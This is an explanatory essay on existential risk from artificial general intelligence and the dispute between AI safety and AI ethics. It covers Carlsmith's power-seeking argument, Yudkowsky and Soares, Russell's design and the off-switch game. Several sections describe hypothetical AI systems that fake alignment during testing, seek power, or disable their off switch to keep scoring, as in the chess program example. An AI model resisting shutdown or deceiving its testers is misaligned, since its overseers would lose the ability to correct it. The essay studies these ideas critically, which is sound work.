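# Existential risk from artificial general intelligence and the case for human-centred AI

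## What are the two sides disagreeing about?

Existential risk from artificial general intelligence is the possibility that an AI system with abilities at least as broad as a person's would cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Researchers who take this possibility seriously want to work out, before such a system exists, how to make it pursue what people intend. Other researchers study the damage that AI systems already do, and want companies and governments to build AI around human judgement and control. The two groups often want to regulate the same companies, and they have quarrelled in public for about a decade.

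### The terms

*Narrow AI* does one kind of task. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. *Generative AI*, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, produces text, images, sound or code using patterns learned from data.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would match humans across most cognitive tasks. A single system might keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and plan its laboratory work, each as well as a competent employee. Definitions vary. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has spoken of tasks in which a machine can replace a "median" human. The British magazine Prospect objects that such definitions include the abilities that companies can measure and sell but leave out empathy and emotional intelligence. Someone who takes AGI to mean a set of office skills can expect it soon, while someone who takes it to mean everything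 a human mind does may think that nobody is close to building it. *Superintelligence* would far exceed the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, including hacking and negotiating.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Training a chatbot to admit ignorance instead of inventing a reference is a small example. A *misaligned* system pursues something else. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) treats as the classic case a machine with the goal of making paperclips, which keeps making them at humanity's expense, though he allows that some readers find it too cartoonish to take seriously. An *existential risk* is a risk of closing off most of what humanity might become. A worldwide dictatorship that no later generation could overthrow would count, even if nobody died.

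*Present harms* are harms that AI systems already in use cause people, such as trauma among workers who filter disturbing output from generative systems. *Human-centred AI* is the design and governance of AI to support human abilities, control and wellbeing. For example, a human-centred diagnostic program would show a doctor which parts of a scan led to its suggestion and leave the diagnosis to her.

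*AI safety* and *AI ethics* are names for research communities. People in AI safety work mainly on misalignment, loss of control and catastrophic misuse. A typical project tests whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. People in AI ethics work mainly on fairness, accountability and harm from systems in use. A typical project checks whether a hiring program marks down women. Neither name describes its community well. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that if "safety" refers only to extinction, then biased police software is not a safety matter for the people it affects. Similarly, concern for distant generations is as much an ethical position as concern for fairness.

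### From Good to the superintelligence statement

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human in all such activities could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) about the difficulty of meeting that condition. The book remains the standard statement of the case that artificial general intelligence is an existential risk, although, as Häggström notes, Bostrom wrote it before the present wave of generative AI.

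For years, people who worked on existential risk from AI had little to do with people who worked on bias or privacy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in late 2022 that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near synonyms, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

A much wider public learned of it in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. They wanted to use the time to write safety protocols that outsiders would audit, and they also asked for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic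 media and liability for harm that AI causes. The letter has 31,810 signatures. Its first footnote cites both Bostrom's book and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

The four criticised the letter in a reply that DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute, published on 31 March. They endorsed the watermarks and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, but rejected nearly everything else. They argued that the risks in the letter were hypothetical and belonged to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Meanwhile, they said, companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media were flooding the public sphere, and power was collecting in a few hands. They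 also objected that the phrase "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, which is a fair question because the letter proposed halting work on such systems.

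The reply overstates its case in claiming that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms. The letter asks about propaganda and lost jobs and demands liability, though it mostly treats these as future problems and never mentions the data workers and artists the reply is concerned with. The two texts overlap a good deal on concrete policy. They disagree about who caused the problems and who should have a say in ending them. The reply calls for gig workers, artists and migrants at automated borders to take part in these decisions, and objects to academics who depend on Silicon Valley money deciding for them.

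Two months later, on 30 May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a much shorter text, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Meta's leaders did not sign. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up discussion. The sentence also committed nobody to a remedy, so the heads of companies racing to build these systems could sign it alongside professors who wanted them to stop. The Center's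 release also called it crucial to address harms that people already feel. Critics paid more attention to how politicians used the sentence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament that September.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, asked for more than a pause. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* that it was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition better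 than the second, because a safe superintelligence that the public did not want would still be prohibited. The second condition, public consent, is close to what Gebru and her co-authors had asked for in 2023.

The signatories were also a broader group. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures in a later newsletter, among them Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. In March 2026 the institute went further by releasing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a joint text with labour unions, faith groups and campaigners from left and right. The institute, which its critics had dismissed as longtermist, was now using much of the vocabulary of human-centred AI. The declaration groups 34 principles under five headings, which Dawn lists and which include keeping humans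 in charge, avoiding concentration of power and corporate accountability.

### Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

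Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was right about what people there believe. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. In a reply reprinted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he also conceded that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. In remarks that got less attention, Hubinger called the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports, that current models pose no risk of extinction and could at worst break into computer systems and damage infrastructure. Like Good, both men fear a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

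Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he had no obvious stake in promoting the company's technology. He told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he expected the race to push it to do so. The episode is decent evidence that some of the people building these systems are frightened, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since neither man published a new argument or result.

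A long critical essay on the affair in Prospect made roughly this complaint. It grants that AI does real damage and could do more in malign hands, but disputes the assumption that those who make a technology know best where it leads. In the essay, Bender, a co-author of Stochastic Parrots, complained that news coverage treats industry insiders as the central experts and puts critics in a box marked "sceptics". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argued that rules written for "a future fantasy" neglect the technology we already have. The essay also draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who worries about what happens when people start to think of themselves as inferior machines.

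### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Reporters and researchers alike often describe all this as a dispute between people who care about the near term and people who care about the long term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers use the two labels inconsistently, sometimes within one definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four things that the labels mix up, each of them a matter of degree:

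- *capabilities*: whether one studies today's systems or much more advanced ones;
- *impacts*: whether one studies immediate effects on society or effects far in the future;
- *certainty*: whether one prefers problems that are well understood or accepts speculative ones;
- *extremity*: whether one studies harms of every size or gives priority to the largest.

A program that predicts where crimes will occur, which a police force uses to plan its patrols, is near-term in its capabilities, since the software exists and does one thing. Its impacts, however, could last for decades. This week it sends officers to certain streets. Officers make arrests where they patrol, the arrests go into the records, and if the next version of the program learns from those records, it will send officers to the same streets again, which could keep a district under heavy policing. The longer-term impacts are less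 certain. An auditor can count this year's stops, but can only guess whether the loop will make a city's inequalities permanent. The harm could also range in extremity from one wrongful search to a police state that no opposition can organise against. Somebody who classifies the program as "near-term" will probably study the stops and ignore the rest. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the field neglects such questions about the lasting effects of present systems.

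The labels "near-term" and "long-term" also lead people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. The governance researcher Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone read this as a disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom over how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Timing has since become even less helpful for telling the two sides apart. Häggström wants to abandon the term "long-term" because many of those who fear a decisive breakthrough in AI now expect it within ten years. Coxon and Hubinger clearly expect it that soon. Discrimination, the standard "near-term" problem, will presumably last much longer than ten years.

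Some of the disagreement is about facts. Bristow and colleagues think much of it comes from different estimates of whether developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control. Many people in AI safety expect that they will, while many in AI ethics consider this negligibly likely for the foreseeable future. This difference leads to disputes about urgency, money and even good faith. Some of the disagreement is about values, and would remain even if both sides agreed on the facts. Someone who believes that the worst-off have the first claim on our help has a reason to work on biased policing whatever the chance of extinction. Counting future generations equally gives people a reason to work on preventing extinction even at low odds.

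### Positions outside the two camps

Because these questions are separate, people combine their answers in ways that don't fit into two camps, as Prospect's essay does. Critics of extinction warnings often treat them as advertising, because a product that might end the world must be impressive. The essay instead argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". On this view, Coxon is sincere but mistaken. His unvested shares are evidence against the advertising theory, but not against the essay's argument.

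In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about existential risk from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His stated reason was that nobody could work on the problem productively yet, though the comparison can also be read as scepticism about the danger. That reason holds only until productive work becomes possible, so someone who accepted it in 2015 could consistently reject it now.

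Others accept both sets of concerns. In *Now, Later, and Lasting*, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) regard both the short-term and long-term effects of AI as critically important and offer ten recommendations meant to address both. Häggström sympathises with AI safety, and he reports that his colleagues there almost never resent AI ethicists' work itself, only the demand to stop talking about extinction. Prunkl and Whittlestone place their own research between the camps, on the medium- and long-term effects of systems close to today's.

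Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, though they do not dismiss the subject. They want researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on the conditions it would need, which can be studied today, such as who owns the infrastructure and how institutions come to depend on it. Häggström identifies a third pole of the debate, the accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and see most restraint as harmful. They reject the demands of both AI safety and AI ethics, and he doubts that anyone can understand the tension between those two camps without taking the accelerationists into account.

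## How does the argument from misaligned AI to human extinction run?

The fear that Coxon and Hubinger described comes from an argument that philosophers and computer scientists have been refining for about two decades. It has five main premises:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals and outperform humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
2. Giving these systems the goals their builders intend will be hard, so some will end up with other goals.
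3. Systems with unintended goals will seek power over people, because power helps with almost any goal.
4. Some of them will succeed, and people will be unable to take the power back.
5. Humanity will then die out or permanently lose control of its future.

Anyone who refutes one premise has refuted this argument, though people could still lose control of AI by some other route.

### Carlsmith's six premises

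*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument in steps that readers can check. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He writes that a power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

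In his report, he asks whether what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware) will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from power over people. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

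| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
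| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

In the second premise, Carlsmith uses "incentives" in an unusual way. If people want tables and can make only flammable ones, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer safe ones. Similarly, people who only want useful software might pay for systems that plan and understand power. He gives a 20 per cent chance that collections of specialised programs will do the work instead.

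He finds the third premise the hardest to judge. Developers create a modern AI system by searching for one that scores well on some measure of behaviour, and they don't directly control or understand the objectives it ends up with. That makes full alignment very difficult. But the premise fails if developers can build systems that behave well in the situations those systems actually meet, which he thinks may be much easier. Testing should also catch many faults. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but only if its goals extend beyond the test, it has enough to gain from deployment, and nobody notices. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) states as a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, which is one requirement for this kind of pretence.

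The threshold in premise 4 is a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and give warning. After a serious one, companies might recall products and governments might ban them. He points out that accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have refrained from cloning humans. He also gives reasons why correction might fail. If AI speeds up its own development, there will be less time to learn from mistakes. Careful developers may lose ground to reckless ones. And a misaligned system might behave well for years after deployment, until seeking power becomes worth the risk.

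The estimate is the product of the premises' probabilities, so changing any one of them changes the result in proportion. Raising premise 3 from 40 to 80 per cent gives about 10 per cent, while cutting premise 5 from 40 to 5 per cent gives 0.6 per cent. Treating the first two premises as certain also gives nearly 10 per cent. Premise 2 already looks close to certain, since companies are competing to sell AI agents that plan and act for their users.

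Carlsmith did not claim much precision. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent, and that his central figure moved between 1 and 10 per cent "depending on my mood". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. When he left the foundation in November 2025 to work on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which covered only the period to 2070.

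### The superforecasters' figures

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting political and economic events, to review the report. Carlsmith published their May 2023 figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. They gave the first three premises higher probabilities than he did (80, 90 and 58 per cent) and the last three much lower ones (25, 5 and 40 per cent). Their overall estimate was 1 per cent.

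The forecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that people would build these systems and find them hard to align, and far more confident that people would stop the damage. Almost all of the disagreement is about what happens after something has gone wrong. Combining the forecasters' first three figures with Carlsmith's last three gives about 10 per cent, while combining his first three with their last three gives about 0.1 per cent.

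Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he pointed out that superforecasters have less of a track record on questions that take decades to resolve. He also thought that premise 6 was largely a question for ethics. He has a good case there, since their 40 per cent may mean that some of them think a world run by AI could still go well. But premise 5 partly concerns how governments and companies respond to disasters, and experienced forecasters ought to have some advantage in predicting that, even over several decades.

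### Does splitting the argument into steps make it look unlikely?

Two days after Carlsmith posted his draft, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to its conclusion, according to the dated copy of Carlsmith's thread. He pointed out that a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe means 95 per cent confidence that there won't be one, which he thought was far too confident. He asked what evidence would justify a higher number if the evidence so far could not.

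Bensinger suspected a case of what Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them and gets a small number. Six steps at 90 per cent each, for example, give a combined probability of only 53 per cent. Carlsmith's report discusses three ways this can mislead.

People may fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. To judge premise 5, they have to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Safeguards have already failed badly in that world, so a further failure is more likely than it seems today. People are also reluctant to give any premise a probability of 99 per cent, so each extra premise lowers the overall probability they arrive at. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false,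 because somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

Carlsmith replied that stating a conclusion in one piece has the opposite fault, because it hides how many things have to happen. Some events do require many conditions. As a check, he reduced the argument from six premises to three, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He acknowledged that this is weak evidence, since he already knew his earlier answer. A forecaster in the same discussion defended the method, saying that in their experience people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that looking at each step separately corrects for this.

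Nate Soares, now the president of MIRI, argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021) that Carlsmith had the structure backwards, because survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. He put the risk above 77 per cent. Eli Lifland made a related objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thought Carlsmith could have considered how people would reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely, instead of how they might avoid one. The two differ because a world that has avoided disaster so far may still be in danger.

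The superforecasters' answers suggest that the bias is real. Multiplying their median probabilities for the premises gives about 0.2 per cent, a fifth of their overall estimate, although the product of a group's medians need not match its median overall estimate. But a bias of that size cannot explain why Carlsmith said 5 per cent and Soares more than 77. Soares's figures were 85, 95 and 95 per cent, and even six premises at 95 per cent each would give about 74 per cent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3 per cent, later 4, when he put his own numbers into Carlsmith's six premises. People get very different results because they disagree widely about alignment and about how well the world would respond.

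### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares published the strongest version of the argument in September 2025. Transformer's *Book Review* recounts that Yudkowsky started out trying to build artificial general intelligence himself, then decided that it would be very hard to control. In an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he wrote that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) opens with that post.

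*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone will die. The book doesn't claim that safe superintelligence is impossible in principle.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow an AI more than they design it. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the output looks right, and nobody can read the system's goals off those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training a system towards one thing tends to produce something that pursues another. Evolution, for example, favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which gave people a taste for sweetness, but people went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence might likewise satisfy its goals in ways that had nothing to do with what its trainers wanted. They argue that most such goals would give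 it no reason to keep humans alive, and that humans would lose any conflict with it.

Carlsmith expects warnings and partial recoveries, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to get only one attempt. They argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough, because nobody would survive to correct a failure.

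The proposed response is a treaty that would halt work towards superintelligence in every country and put the most powerful computer chips under international monitoring. States would enforce it, if necessary by destroying a data centre that broke the rules.

### How reviewers received the book

The book reached number eight in non-fiction on Apple Books and number two in Britain, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several well-known scientists endorsed it, though not all endorsed its conclusion. In the blurbs collected in *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*, the geneticist George Church says that the book shows how to prevent superhuman AI from killing everyone, while Yoshua Bengio says only that exploring such possibilities helps bring out important risks and questions.

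Reviewers who share much of the authors' concern still found fault with the book. Transformer's reviewer thought it should be a wake-up call but called it a chore to read. Clara Collier's review in Asterisk magazine, *More Was Possible*, judged it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with premises that they never fully explain. The argument depends most on the premise that there will be only one attempt. The authors support this premise with the difference between systems too weak to take over and systems that are not. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that engineers will learn too little from studying the weaker systems. If capabilities rise gradually, engineers could learn a good deal about each generation of systems from the one before.

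Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for doom, but complained that it offers too little evidence to deserve that description. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but the complaint is fair. The book's introduction had already argued that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, nobody can track each molecule of an ice cube in hot water, yet everyone knows that the cube will melt. But people know this because they have seen ice melt many times, and nobody has observed a superintelligence.

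In *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog accepted that AI will bring serious problems that call for global cooperation, but he estimated a low probability of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. A defender of the book accused him of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kraus concluded that the questions on which the case depends are still open. Mindplex published an openly hostile article, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025).

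Some of the argument was about tactics. Scott Alexander, in the *Book Review* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasted MIRI with the incrementalists, who think that moderate language keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI is betting that the public is tired of careful messaging and will respond to people who say plainly what they believe. That may well be good strategy, but readers who reject the claim that extinction is nearly certain may also dismiss a 10 per cent chance of it.

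### Russell's proposal to change how machines work

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is more moderate. Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, begins from what he calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas now survive only if humans let them, because human ancestors became more intelligent. Humans could put themselves in the same position by building machines more intelligent than they are. Carlsmith finds this kind of comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. People can also shape the machines they build, whereas the ancestors of today's apes had no say in how humans turned out.

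Russell agrees that people can shape machines' goals but thinks they are doing it the wrong way. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can. If they leave something out, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, a more capable machine does more damage. Russell proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain of what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

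Uncertainty of this kind gives a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a program could book a hotel whose value to its user is anywhere from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. If the program books at once, the average result is +10. If it asks first, she refuses in the 40 per cent of cases where the value is negative, for a result of zero. In the other 60 per cent she agrees, and the value averages +30. Asking therefore yields +18 on average, so the program does better by letting her stop it.

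The calculation assumes that she knows what she wants, that asking her takes little time or effort, and that engineers can build a system with this aim. Today's leading systems are trained in the way Carlsmith describes, without anyone writing down the final objective, so Russell's design is still a research programme.

### Where the three versions differ

All three versions include the premise that capable machines with the wrong goals would be dangerous, and they differ most on how hard alignment is. Carlsmith originally gave a 40 per cent probability to the premise that building a safe system is much harder than building a dangerous one that looks attractive. Russell thinks the usual way of specifying objectives will fail but that a different design could work. Yudkowsky and Soares think nothing resembling current methods will work on a superintelligence.

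They also disagree about whether people could recover from a failure. Carlsmith gives recovery a substantial chance, and Yudkowsky and Soares give it almost none. Russell wants machines to accept correction before they become powerful, so that the question is never tested. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found the same disagreement in a wider debate. They used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, a prominent optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a prominent pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not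 a representative sample, but the superforecasters' figures also raise the question of whether people could recover.

The remedies these writers propose differ less than they used to. Carlsmith deliberately recommended none in his 2021 report. By 2025 he wanted both research on making advanced systems safe and "capability restraint", his term for coordinated and enforceable limits on development. He wrote that no company, including his new employer, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try with present knowledge. Russell wants researchers to replace the fixed objective, and has since signed the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a conditional prohibition. Yudkowsky and Soares want development halted first, and don't expect alignment research at anything like its present level to produce a solution in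 time.

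## Would an advanced AI's goals conflict with human survival?

Carlsmith's premises about unintended goals and power-seeking rest on two older claims, which took their standard form in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (one an agent pursues for its own sake). If it is true, a machine could be far more intelligent than people and care nothing for them. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. If this is also true, a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could still conflict with people over what it needs.

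### Could a brilliant machine have a pointless goal?

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The same skill could serve a plan to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

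A brilliant machine might keep counting sand even though doing so is pointless. To show why, Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man could be excellent at planning either way, and so could a machine with equally odd preferences. He argues that even if there are moral facts that every fully rational being would obey, a machine might lack whatever it takes to grasp them and still be very powerful.

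The orthogonality thesis is about which machines are possible, not which ones developers will build. Bostrom guessed that it would probably be easier to build a machine that cared only about the digits of pi than one that cared about human welfare. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow notes that a system people train for a task seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to have any of the countless other goals it could have had. He considers this an obvious doubt but sets it aside for the sake of argument.

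### Why a chess program might resist being switched off

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued for instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot, which he expected to behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play once it is unplugged. It will improve its own software, because learning faster will make it play better from then on. It will protect its goal from changes, much as a book lover would refuse a treatment that would make him want to burn books. It will also take resources from other machines, because its goal gives it no reason to care who else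 needs them.

Bostrom's list of convergent means is similar: survival, stable goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. But he dislikes the word "drives" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any urge to, because not filing would interfere with their other plans. A machine could protect itself for the same sort of reason, without fearing death. Bostrom also warns that a modest goal may not limit the resources a machine seeks. An agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue unless it had something better to do.

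An ordinary task can give an AI a reason to avoid being shut down. Suppose a chess program scores one point for each game it wins, and would win 90 games over the next week if left running. There is a 30 per cent chance that its operator will switch it off before the first game. If the program leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 90 = 63 points. If it can disable the switch without losing any points, its expected score is 90. A program that always picks the option with the higher expected score will disable the switch, even though it gets no points for survival itself.

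If the program instead has the kind of aim that Russell proposes, it tries to benefit its operator but is unsure how much she values the games. It assigns a 70 per cent chance to their being worth 90 to her, and a 30 per cent chance to their being worth −200 because she needs the computer for something urgent. She knows which is true and will switch the program off in exactly the cases where the games would harm her, so leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.7 × 90 = 63. Disabling the switch is now worth only 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 200 = 3. The last row of the table repeats the calculation for a milder harm.

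| What the program tries to maximise | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 63 | 90 |
| Benefit to the operator, if unwanted games cost her 200 | 63 | 3 |
| Benefit to the operator, if unwanted games cost her 10 | 63 | 60 |

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves the general result behind these figures, which is also the basis of Russell's design. If the human always chooses what is better for her, a machine that works for her benefit never does worse by letting her decide. It does strictly better if it assigns some probability to its plan being good for her and some to its being bad. The second chess program therefore treats the operator's hand on the switch as evidence that its plan was bad, while the first treats it as an accident that lowers its score.

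The proof holds only if the human never makes mistakes. Suppose the operator makes the wrong choice one time in twenty. If unwanted games would mean a loss of 200 for her, leaving the switch alone is still worth about 57, far more than the 3 from disabling it. If the loss would be only 10, leaving the switch alone is worth 59.7, slightly less than the 60 from disabling it, so the program would disable it for her own good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A machine that is certain of what its user wants has a reason to overrule her whenever she might choose wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, with a human who makes mistakes, a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

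This is awkward for designers, because a machine usually becomes more certain as it learns about its user. The car also shows that deferring isn't always the better choice.

### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for extinction risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence like a human's, only more of it, which is why superintelligence would escape control. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. People with general intelligence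 also reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so Müller and Cannon see no reason to suppose that a machine with general intelligence would keep a monstrous goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence may be as harmless as today's Go programs, which beat every human player.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go program. In the usual story, the program realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To realise this, it has to think about the world beyond the game. Müller and Cannon ask why such a program would never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose that it can have one kind of thought but not the other.

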